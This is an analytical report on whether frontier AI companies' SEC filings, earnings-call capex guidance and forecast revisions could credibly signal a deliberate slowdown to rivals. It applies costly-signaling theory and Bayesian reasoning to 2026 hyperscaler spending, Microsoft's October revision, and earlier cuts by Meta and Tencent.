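# Capital Spending Disclosures and Earnings Guidance as Signals of AI Restraint

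## What AI companies tell investors, and what a rival could learn from it

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors how they spend their money. At companies that build artificial intelligence, much of that money goes to data centers and the chips inside them, which train new AI models and run finished ones for customers. Their financial disclosures are therefore a partial record of how fast they are trying to move. Restraint here means a developer's deliberate choice to advance frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, more slowly than it could. If one developer exercised restraint, would its disclosures show this to the others?

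The answer matters because developers watch each other. Suppose two of them would each prefer to go more slowly, provided the other did the same. A developer that slows alone loses customers and staff to its rival, and the technology arrives about as soon as it would have anyway. So each keeps going until it has good reason to think the other has stopped. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and a private decision to slow does nothing to solve it, since the rival goes on assuming the worst. (A developer that wants to race whatever anyone else does is a different case, and no disclosure will move it.)

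Financial disclosures have some practical advantages as a source of assurance. Companies already publish them on a known timetable, under laws that punish false statements, and a rival can read them without asking permission. But companies write them for investors, who want to know about revenue and profit and have little reason to ask what a given cluster of chips is training. A rival could also mistake a late delivery of chips for restraint and slow down in response, or mistake real restraint for financial weakness and speed up.

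An AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whether it owns or rents its data centers. A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) or Meta. Alphabet and Meta also train frontier models, so they are both AI labs and hyperscalers. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, chips, buildings and power equipment. Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results or spending.

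*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of cloud companies' spending, adds up the guidance that the four hyperscalers gave in October and gets $720–740 billion of capex for 2026. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Over the same year, their combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, fell by 70% to about $62 billion. These totals show no sign of restraint, and early comments from the companies point to higher spending again in 2027. The totals are also an imprecise measure of AI spending. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division and the rest went to its other operations, which include warehouses and delivery vans.

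### The documents and how far to trust them

The most reliable figures are in the annual report, which US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 10-K. An independent auditor tests the financial statements and their notes against the company's records and signs an opinion on them. The opinion does not cover management's discussion of the year, where a company often describes its spending plans.

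A company files a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. US companies have filed these unaudited reports alongside the audited 10-K since 1970, according to Cohen Milstein's *SEC to Propose Rule Easing Financial Reporting Frequency from Quarterly to Semiannual* (2025). An auditor still reviews the quarterly statements, questioning management and comparing figures across periods, but does not test the underlying records as in a full audit. The difference probably matters little for a number as simple as cash paid for servers and buildings, but it matters more for figures that depend on management's judgment.

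A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), files a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which investors read before they buy. The prospectus contains audited accounts for past years, a long list of risks and a description of who controls the company, and it is often outsiders' first proper look at the company's finances. The SEC does not vouch for the prospectus's accuracy, so readers rely on the auditor and on the company's fear of being sued. Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, that the preliminary prospectus is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

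An S-1 can also help a rival work out who inside the company could order a slowdown, which spending tables don't show. Anthropic explains that a trust with no financial stake in the company elects the majority of its directors, and that a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors therefore have legal room to give up some profit for safety, but that doesn't show whether they would.

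Companies also hold earnings calls when they announce quarterly results. Executives read prepared remarks and take questions from analysts, and no auditor checks what they say. Companies give most of their public capex guidance in these calls and the accompanying announcements. No US rule requires a company to give guidance, but if it does so with proper warnings, the law largely protects it from shareholder lawsuits when the forecast turns out wrong. This protection does not cover IPOs, which is one reason prospectuses seldom contain forecasts.

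An earnings call can nonetheless supply the reason for a change in spending, which the accounts leave out. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts on October 28 that capex for calendar 2026 would reach about $170 billion, down from the $175 billion given in July, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. A competitor with only those two numbers would see a company trimming its plans. Spending in the latest quarter had risen from the quarter before, to $45.2 billion, though by less than analysts predicted. Hood said that the figure reflected some late deliveries of capacity from third parties, and that demand still exceeded supply. Her explanation implies that Microsoft would have spent more if it could, but the competitor has to take her word for it, because the audited accounts don't show why money went unspent.

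A rival would therefore struggle to use these disclosures to detect early that a company had decided to slow down. The decision would show up first in a spending forecast, which no outsider has verified, whereas auditors check the figures for money already spent. Forecasts are also coarse. Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026 runs from $195 billion to $205 billion, so the company could drop a project worth several billion dollars without changing the range.

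### Whether companies must still report every quarter

US public companies must file quarterly reports for now, but on May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed making them optional. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let a company file one half-year report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of its three 10-Qs. An auditor would review the half-year accounts but not audit them. Companies would choose each year by ticking a box on the cover of the 10-K, according to Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026), so rivals would know in advance which companies would not be filing quarterly.

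Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of August 8, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that it overstates the benefits of less frequent reporting and understates the harms.

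Half-yearly reporting would delay evidence of a slowdown by months. Suppose a large company whose financial year is the calendar year decides on July 1 to slow down and cuts its spending the same day. Under the present rules, it has 40 days after the end of September to file its 10-Q, so the lower figure is public by about November 9, a little over four months after the decision. With half-yearly reports, the next filing to cover July would be the annual report, due around March 1, eight months after the decision. A rival choosing whether to start its next training run may not be able to wait that long.

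Voluntary disclosure would fill part of the gap. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), many companies that switched to semiannual reporting would probably still release important figures every quarter, at least at first, partly to maintain communication with investors and to open the periods in which insiders may trade. They would most likely still report headline capex. They would be less likely to publish the notes to the accounts, which disclose leases and purchase commitments, often well before the money is paid, because a voluntary release can omit them.

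### Who discloses what

A company's disclosure duties depend on where it lists its shares, not on how advanced its models are, so disclosure among frontier developers is patchy.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | What a rival can read |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | Listed in the US | Audited annual and reviewed quarterly accounts, earnings calls, capex guidance |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | The IPO prospectus, with annual and quarterly reports to follow |
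| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's accounts, which cover the whole group |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential draft S-1 at the SEC | The company's own statements and press reports |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Listed in Hong Kong, the US or both | Audited annual accounts and unaudited results during the year |
| Other private companies and state-run programs | Unlisted | Little or nothing |

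The two newly listed groups differ in how much a rival can learn from their accounts. Anthropic does little besides AI, so a change in its total spending gives some indication of its AI work. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company whose shares were due to start trading on June 11, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). How much a competitor can learn about xAI depends on how finely SpaceX breaks down its accounts. If SpaceX reported only a group total, higher spending on launches could hide a cut in AI spending.

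OpenAI is the largest gap in these disclosures. It announced on June 8 that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement, which lets a company begin the regulator's review without making its accounts public, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026). In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because a leak seemed likely, and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. The confidential stage can last months. Anthropic began its own on June 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, and its S-1 became public almost five months later. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

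Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders piece its finances together from interviews and leaks, which are a poor guide, as the delay of its IPO shows. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that it would be ill-advised to go public "given everything happening with safety" and that the company felt no pressure to do so. By the end of October, OpenAI had cut the target for its private funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). Altman's reason may well have been the real one, and the weaker demand came to light later, but a rival has no accounts to check it against.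 The delay, which Altman explains by safety, also keeps OpenAI's accounts private for longer, so other safety-minded developers will find it harder to judge what the company is doing.

Listed Chinese companies fall somewhere in between. Hong Kong's exchange requires accounts only twice a year, and foreign companies listed in the US must file annual reports but not 10-Qs, yet Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all publish quarterly results. A private lab funded by its founders or by venture capital doesn't have to publish accounts, and a government program may have reasons to hide its budget. These gaps weaken the signal even among companies that disclose a great deal. Alphabet might be convinced that Microsoft had slowed and still press on because it could not see what OpenAI or a state laboratory was doing. Some information about unlisted labs does appear in the filings of companies that rent them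 computing power.

### From a decision to a rival's conclusion

One company's restraint can influence another through its financial disclosures only if executives' decision to slow down changes what the company plans to spend. It might not, because a lab could postpone a training run and use the same chips to serve paying customers, leaving capex unchanged. A lab that rents its data centers has little capex to cut, so the change would appear instead as a smaller computing bill or a smaller contract with a supplier.

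The new plan then has to appear in a disclosure, either soon in unaudited guidance or later in the audited accounts. Accounting choices and a wide guidance range can make the plan harder to discern.

Last, a rival has to interpret the disclosure correctly. Lower spending could reflect restraint, but it could equally reflect late chips, a shortage of electricity, cheaper hardware, disappointed customers or lenders who want their money back. An executive with any of those problems might prefer to describe the cut as caution. The rival will want to know whether the cut would have been too expensive for a company that was only pretending to show restraint.

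## What makes a spending cut believable as restraint

A company that has really slowed down and one that only wants its rivals to think so can both announce lower spending. Employers face the same problem in hiring, because they can't see beforehand how productive applicants are and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that education can help employers tell applicants apart only if it requires more money or effort from the less productive ones. If it required the same from everyone, all applicants would respond to the wages on offer in the same way, and employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

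Spence used "signal" only for things an applicant can change, such as education, and called fixed traits "indices". A company can choose how many chips to order, but not when the local utility connects a site to the grid. A late connection is therefore evidence of what the company can do, but not much evidence of what it wants to do.

### Why the bluffer must pay more

Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Education doesn't affect their productivity. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else, so workers have no reason to choose any amount other than zero or *y\**.

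A less productive worker gets 2 − *y\** by meeting the requirement and 1 with no education, so won't meet it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *y\**/2 by meeting it, so will do so if *y\** is below 2. Everyone would meet a requirement of 0.5 and nobody would meet one of 3, but any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups and makes the employer's belief about educated workers correct.

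A costly signal is an action that others believe because a bluffer would lose too much by imitating it. In a race between AI labs, the bluffer is a lab that plans to keep racing and hopes its rival will relax. The rival has to judge whether the signal is honest, as an employer does with a job applicant. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026), a study of how states signal their intentions, points out that an honest sender need not lose anything by sending the signal.

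Spence's workers all gain the same raise from being taken for productive, but a bluffing lab may gain more from being believed than an honest one does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies this problem in a related case, where the United States tries to convince other governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper also calls this restraint, although it concerns how a country uses AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Both a peaceful and an aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would gain more from avoiding it because it could go on to dominate its adversaries. It would therefore make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would make to be believed.

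Suppose a lab that is slowing down would gain $3 billion from being believed, while a lab that is bluffing would gain $5 billion because it expects to win the customers its rival gives up. If sending the signal cost each lab $4 billion, only the honest lab would be deterred. A useful signal has to cost the honest lab less than $3 billion and the bluffing lab more than $5 billion. Giving up a data center might work if the site is worth $2 billion to a lab with little further use for it and $6 billion to a lab that is still racing.

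The political scientist Andrew Kydd arrived at a similar condition in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, which discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In Kydd's model, trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. The condition seems plausible for AI labs, because a lab that truly wants a joint slowdown should accept a larger risk of falling behind than one that mainly wants to win.

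### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that would be costly to abandon, such as a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

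In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two types of signal differ in when the sender takes a loss and whether that loss depends on what the sender does next. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples from AI |
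|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models, policy statements, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does next | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centers |
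| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost later, depending on what it does | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, work on industry standards |

CSET's brief defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. This describes tied hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender bears either way. The brief's case study of private companies and the release of language models includes Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude, which meant giving up business the company might have won by launching sooner.

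Quek tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country nothing, a little (2 on a scale of 10) or a great deal (10). Large sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible than no cost did, but small ones did not. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were small. The participants were members of the public judging threats, so the results are only suggestive for executives judging a competitor's restraint, but they give little reason to expect a modest penalty to add much credibility.

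Restraint may also be harder to signal than a threat. Yoder argues that a state that truly means to stand firm loses nothing by committing itself to a penalty for backing down, because it will never incur that penalty. Most signals of peaceful intent, by contrast, leave even an honest state more exposed to third parties. A lab that slows down to reassure one rival has the same problem, because it also falls behind the others.

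### What four financial acts would cost

The table uses Quek's definitions to classify four of the ways a company could show investors a slowdown, and compares what each would cost.

| Act | Mechanism | Cost to a company that is slowing | Cost to a company that is pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting lower spending on an earnings call | Tied hands, weakly | Almost nothing if it keeps to the forecast | Some loss of reputation when spending comes in higher |
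| Cancelling a contract and paying a termination fee | Sunk cost | The fee, and capacity it has less use for | The fee, and capacity it wanted, unless it finds a replacement |
| Writing off a site | Mostly a sunk cost | Lower reported profit | Lower reported profit, and the site's capacity if it really gives the site up |
| Leaving paid-for capacity idle | Installment cost | Continuing bills, and some lost revenue | Continuing bills, lost revenue and lost ground in the race |

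A forecast is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that someone can make without giving anything up. The same was true of the July 2026 statement in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that critics dismissed it as virtue signaling and complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself.

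A spending forecast is somewhat better than such a statement, because it contains a number outsiders can later check against the accounts. Companies that report every few months also have a reputation to protect, unlike the job seekers in Spence's model, who enter the market too rarely to build one. But the penalty for exceeding the forecast may be small. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or didn't punish broken assurances at all. Shareholders could be just as forgiving of a company that spent more than it had forecast and earned more as a result.

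Cancelling a contract costs money, though perhaps less than it seems. Suppose a lab has agreed to rent $10 billion of computing over five years and can leave for a fee of $1 billion. A lab that is bluffing about restraint pays the same fee as an honest one, so the fee doesn't help a rival tell them apart. The lost capacity is better evidence, because a bluffer still wants it. Cancelling hurts the bluffer's ability to compete if chips are scarce and another customer takes its place. But if it can sign with a different supplier a month later, it has lost $1 billion and a little time. A rival therefore also has to look at the lab's other commitments. Microsoft, for example, cancelled some data-center leases in 2025 while it continued building elsewhere.

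A write-off may be weaker evidence of restraint than a spending cut. It records a loss of value on land or buildings the company has already paid for, so no cash changes hands. Management has to justify the loss to an auditor, which makes a write-off harder to fake than a forecast. But a company can write down a half-built site, keep the land and its grid connection, and start building again when it likes. Selling the site to a competitor would be much stronger evidence, since the company could not easily get it back.

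Idle capacity is the most expensive of the four to sustain, so it ought to be the most convincing, but financial disclosures can't show it. Many computing contracts are take-or-pay, which means that the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. A lab that leaves such capacity idle keeps paying and gets nothing for it, and a bluffer that did the same would lose the race it was trying to win. But the payments look identical in the accounts whether or not the chips are running, so a bluffer can claim the chips are idle while using them. A lab can also switch idle chips back on in a day, while an empty plot of land takes years to become a data center.

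None of the four is a reducible cost, the kind that worked at low prices in Quek's experiment. A reducible cost for restraint would be something like a deposit that a company gets back if it stays slow. Patell and Guest consider a version for governments, in which a state places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. They regard this as one of the more promising mechanisms, but there is little experience with it, and the deposit would have to exceed what a cheat could gain. Prepaying for chips, which is already ordinary business, has the opposite effect. A lab that prepays recovers its money only by taking the chips, which makes racing cheaper and slowing more expensive. Companies' existing contracts are therefore better suited to showing that they mean to race than that they mean to slow down.

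Patell and Guest describe two further problems, which apply to all of these acts. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to an organization that had pulled far ahead in AI, so a penalty that deters a bluffer now may not deter it later. Intentions and leaders also change. A sincere chief executive can accept a large financial loss to signal restraint, and a successor can start racing again the following year.

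### Whether a cut that saves money is a sacrifice

A skeptic could object that most spending cuts are the opposite of a costly signal. In Spence's model, workers spend money and effort on education, but a company that cancels a $10 billion project for a $1 billion fee keeps $9 billion. The cut raises its free cash flow and may please some of its investors, so it doesn't look like a sacrifice.

A spending cut saves money, but in a race the company also gives up whatever the capacity would have brought it. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has described this loss, arguing that a lab that halted development alone would fall behind technically and commercially. The loss helps make a cut believable as restraint because it hurts a lab that is racing more than one that has decided to slow down.

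The reply works well against bluffers, but a rival also has to consider companies that aren't trying to signal anything. A lab that has lost customers doesn't need the extra capacity and loses little by giving it up. Another might be cautious about its finances. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive was asked whether the company was investing too little in computing, given that it expected very powerful AI within a few years. A company's spending can evidently look low for its beliefs without anyone taking this as proof of restraint.

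A spending cut is stronger evidence of restraint when business is good. If customers are waiting for capacity and lenders are willing to finance it, a company that cancels a data center is giving up revenue it could almost certainly have had. If demand is weak, the company may only be limiting its losses.

### How far a cut should move a rival's estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much these other explanations matter. Suppose a rival starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a certain company is slowing down. If it is slowing, there is a 50% chance that it will visibly cut its spending. If it isn't, there is still a 10% chance of a cut, either as a bluff or for some unrelated reason. After seeing a cut, the rival should think:

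P(slowing | cut) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 36%

In a group of 100 such companies, ten are slowing, and five of those cut their spending. Nine of the 90 that are not slowing also cut theirs, so only five of the 14 companies that cut are showing restraint.

Now suppose that chips are late everywhere or credit is tight, and cuts for other reasons rise from 10% to 30%. Twenty-seven of the 90 companies that aren't slowing now make cuts, and the probability that a company making a cut is slowing falls to 5/32, or about 16%. A slowing company's cut is now a weaker signal, even though the company has done nothing differently, because more of the other companies are making cuts too.

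Whether 36% is enough depends on what the rival could gain or lose. Suppose it values a joint slowdown at 3, racing while the other company slows at 2, a race between the two at 1, and slowing alone at 0. If *p* is the probability that the other company is slowing, the rival can expect 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. It does better by slowing only if *p* is above 50%. With these values, the rival would race even in the more favorable of the two cases, although it would prefer that both companies slowed.

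To convince this rival, the company needs to do something that companies that aren't slowing would rarely do. If only 1% of them would do it, compared with 50% of companies that are slowing, the probability that the company is slowing rises to about 85%. But an act expensive enough to deter the first group may also deter the second. If only 5% of companies that are slowing were willing, the probability would fall back to 36%, because they would again be only five times as likely to act as the others.

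A rival can also combine evidence. Two independent signs, each five times as likely under restraint as without it, would raise the rival's estimate that a company is showing restraint from 10% to about 74%. In practice the signs are seldom independent. An electricity shortage could lead a company to lower its forecast and cancel a lease in the same quarter, and a rival that counted these as two independent signs would be too confident.

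Not cutting spending is also evidence, though usually weaker. In the original example, 5 of the 10 companies that are slowing keep their spending steady, as do 81 of the 90 that aren't. Steady spending therefore lowers the probability of restraint from 10% to about 6%. But a developer may be able to slow down without spending less, by moving chips from training to other work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed, and its definition does not mention spending.

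If only 20% of companies that slow down also cut their spending, eight of the ten keep it steady, and seeing steady spending lowers the rival's estimate only from 10% to 8/89, or about 9%. Existing contracts make this case more likely, because a lab with five years of take-or-pay commitments could stop training new models tomorrow and its computing bill would hardly change until the contracts ran out.

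## Capital spending forecasts and their revisions

A slowdown is most likely to appear first in a company's capital spending forecast. The forecast includes purchases that managers approved at very different times, from buildings they planned years ago to chips they ordered a few months before delivery, so a new decision affects some parts of it much sooner than others.

### How a company builds a forecast

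Companies start planning their capital spending by estimating demand. On Microsoft's January call, Hood said the company first sets aside new chips for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and for research and development, then gives the rest to Azure, its cloud business. Customers had already contracted for many of the chips for most of their expected useful life. If Microsoft slowed its own research, waiting customers could take the freed chips, and the spending forecast might not change.

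The company also has to secure land and electricity and put up a building before it can install any servers. Hood said large sites such as those in Atlanta and Wisconsin take several years to deliver. Servers cost the most. Alphabet planned to spend around 60% of its 2026 capex on them and the rest on data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026).

In July, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood replied that chips, the company's largest category of spending, have fairly short lead times, so it could slow those purchases, and that it could also change the timing of much of its construction (Microsoft, 2026). A company that wanted to slow down for other reasons could do the same. Its chip purchases would probably fall first, while work continued on half-finished buildings.

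Forecasts also change with prices. In April, Microsoft expected to spend roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, about $25 billion of it because of higher component prices. The same equipment would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices. A company that kept its budget at $165 billion through such a price rise would get about 13% less equipment, but a rival that watched only the dollar figure would miss the reduction.

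Last, the company has to estimate what will arrive before the year ends. If $15 billion of servers are due in three equal batches in October, November and December, and every batch is a month late, the last one arrives in January and this year's capex falls by $5 billion, although the company still gets everything it ordered. Leases can cause larger jumps. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, in capex on the day the lease begins.

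### The forecasts for 2026

Companies announce their forecasts with their results and can revise them every three months. The table shows what the four hyperscalers expected to spend in calendar 2026, mostly using figures collected by Fitzgerald. The first column covers the results season that ran from January into February.

| Company | January–February | July | October | What it said about 2027 |
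|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | It expects to spend "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | It expects a significant increase |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | Its July outlook did not go beyond 2026 |
| Microsoft | No annual figure | About $175 billion | About $170 billion | It expects spending to accelerate between January and June |

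The companies do not all define capex the same way, so the figures are better for tracking one company over time than for ranking the four. Between the start of the year and October, Amazon raised its forecast by 10%, Alphabet raised the midpoint of its range by 11%, and Meta raised its midpoint by 12%.

Outside analysts had expected lower spending. *The $600 billion wave of AI 'capex' growth boosting stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in January, Goldman Sachs predicted $539 billion of AI capex for the year and Bank of America $641 billion. Analysts at Wells Fargo saw a sharp slowdown in the consensus forecast but warned that the previous year's consensus had been far too low. Just before Alphabet's July results, analysts on average expected it to spend $187.8 billion in 2026, about $12 billion less than the midpoint of the range it then announced. When most forecasts rise during the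 year, a company that keeps its January figure is unusual, so a rival should compare that company's forecast with those of its peers as well as with its own earlier one.

Forecast ranges also narrow during the year. Meta's was $20 billion wide in January and $10 billion wide in October. By autumn, a company has spent most of the year's money and ordered much of the remaining equipment, so slowing down then would have little effect on the annual total and would mainly affect the following year. Amazon and Alphabet have described that year's spending only with adjectives, not figures. If Alphabet cut a planned 2027 increase from $80 billion to $40 billion, it could still truthfully call the increase significant.

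### Which year Microsoft's figure covers

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so its fiscal 2027 began in July 2026. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hood forecasts capex of more than $50 billion for October to December and gives a total of about $170 billion "for the calendar year", not the fiscal year.

Confusing the two years could make Microsoft seem to be slowing down. It spent $45.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the second. If the second half of the year only matched the first, the total would exceed $190 billion, and Hood expects the second half to be higher. A rival that mistook $170 billion for the fiscal-year forecast would underestimate Microsoft's planned spending by at least $20 billion.

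### The October revision

The midpoints of the four July forecasts add up to $732.5 billion:

220 + 200 + 137.5 + 175 = 732.5

In October they came to $730 billion:

220 + 200 + 140 + 170 = 730

Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast by $5 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount, which lifted its midpoint by $2.5 billion. The combined total fell by only about a third of 1%, but the fall came after months of increases, and a developer hoping for a slowdown might have taken it as an early sign of one.

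The numbers fit Hood's explanation that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Microsoft now expected that capacity in the first half of 2027. In July she had forecast more than $50 billion of capex for July to September, and Microsoft spent $45.2 billion. The shortfall nearly equals the cut to the annual forecast, so the cut seems to reflect that one quarter's delay. Hood also forecast faster growth at Azure, which does not suggest a retreat.

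A supplier's results also suggest a delay. IREN, which rents computing capacity to Microsoft, postponed a target for its AI cloud revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The article also cites reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, so Microsoft may want some of the late capacity less than the rest. If Hood is right, most of the missing spending should appear by June 2027, but a rival could not check this until the July results.

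Microsoft had lowered its forecast by more in July, from $190 billion to $175 billion. The company had begun to assume that its buildings would last longer, which moved some future leases into a category it excludes from capex. Hood said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Between April and October, the forecast fell by $20 billion, or more than 10%. Microsoft attributed $15 billion of the drop to accounting and $5 billion to late deliveries.

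More cuts of this kind could appear in January 2027. Alphabet had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so it must spend at least $63 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of its range. That is 23% more than it spent in the third quarter, which was a record. Meta must spend at least $49 billion, 41% more than in the third quarter. A few late shipments could leave either company short of its forecast even if its plans haven't changed.

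### Two earlier cuts

Meta made a much larger cut in 2022 and 2023. In October 2022 it expected to spend $34–39 billion the following year. In November, when it also announced 11,000 layoffs, it lowered the top of the range to $37 billion. In February 2023 it cut the whole range to $30–33 billion, saying it was moving to a cheaper data-center design that could handle both AI and other work. In July it cut the range again, to $27–30 billion, citing savings on servers, mainly non-AI servers, and delays in projects and equipment deliveries that would push some spending into 2024.

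Meta spent about $28 billion in 2023, 23% less than the midpoint of its first forecast, but it kept developing AI. It released its first Llama language model in the same month as the February cut, and Llama 2 eight days before the July cut. Its capex then rose to about $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025. A rival that read the falling forecasts as restraint would have relaxed just as Meta was becoming a serious competitor in large language models.

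Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging app WeChat, spent less on capital projects in 2025 than it had forecast. In March it told investors to expect capital spending equal to a low-teens percentage of revenue. In the third quarter it spent 13 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier, and in November it said the year's total would be below its March guidance but above the 2024 level. Management blamed a limited supply of AI chips and said that its AI strategy had not changed.

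Tencent's revenue for 2025 was about 750 billion yuan, so spending even 12% of it would have meant 90 billion. The company spent just under 80 billion, slightly more than in 2024, and planned to increase spending in 2026. A rival had some outside evidence for the company's explanation, because US export controls on advanced chips were public and affected other Chinese buyers too. The shortfall left Tencent with fewer chips than it wanted, which may have slowed its work on AI. But a rival could not tell from it whether Tencent would slow down by choice, and any effect would last only as long as the shortage.

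These cases are too few to show how often companies cut their forecasts for ordinary reasons, but they suggest that such cuts are common enough to weaken the signal considerably. In the earlier calculation, assuming more cuts for other reasons lowered the probability of restraint from 36% to 16%.

### What the law puts behind a forecast

The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false or misleading statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Supreme Court's test for materiality, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker intended to deceive them or was reckless about the truth, and that the deception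 cost them money.

The safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Many courts hold that either condition is enough, so careful warnings may protect even a forecast that the executive did not believe. The SEC can still bring its own case.

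Earnings calls therefore open with a standard warning. Before Hood gave her July forecast, Microsoft's head of investor relations told listeners that actual results could differ materially, referred them to the risks in the company's SEC filings, and said Microsoft undertook no duty to update its forward-looking statements. Meta (2026) attached a similar disclaimer to the July results release that contained its capex range.

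The safe harbor excludes IPOs, and investors who sue over a misleading registration statement do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A company would therefore face more legal risk for a misleading capex forecast in a prospectus than for one on an earnings call. After its IPO, a company such as Anthropic can use the safe harbor for its quarterly guidance.

The safe harbor protects predictions more than statements about the present. Hood's forecast of $170 billion is a prediction, but a claim that suppliers delivered late is a statement of fact, and the safe harbor would not protect her if she had invented the delay. So the explanation for a revision can carry more legal risk than the revised number. The same would apply if a company told investors that it had cut its chip orders to postpone a training run.

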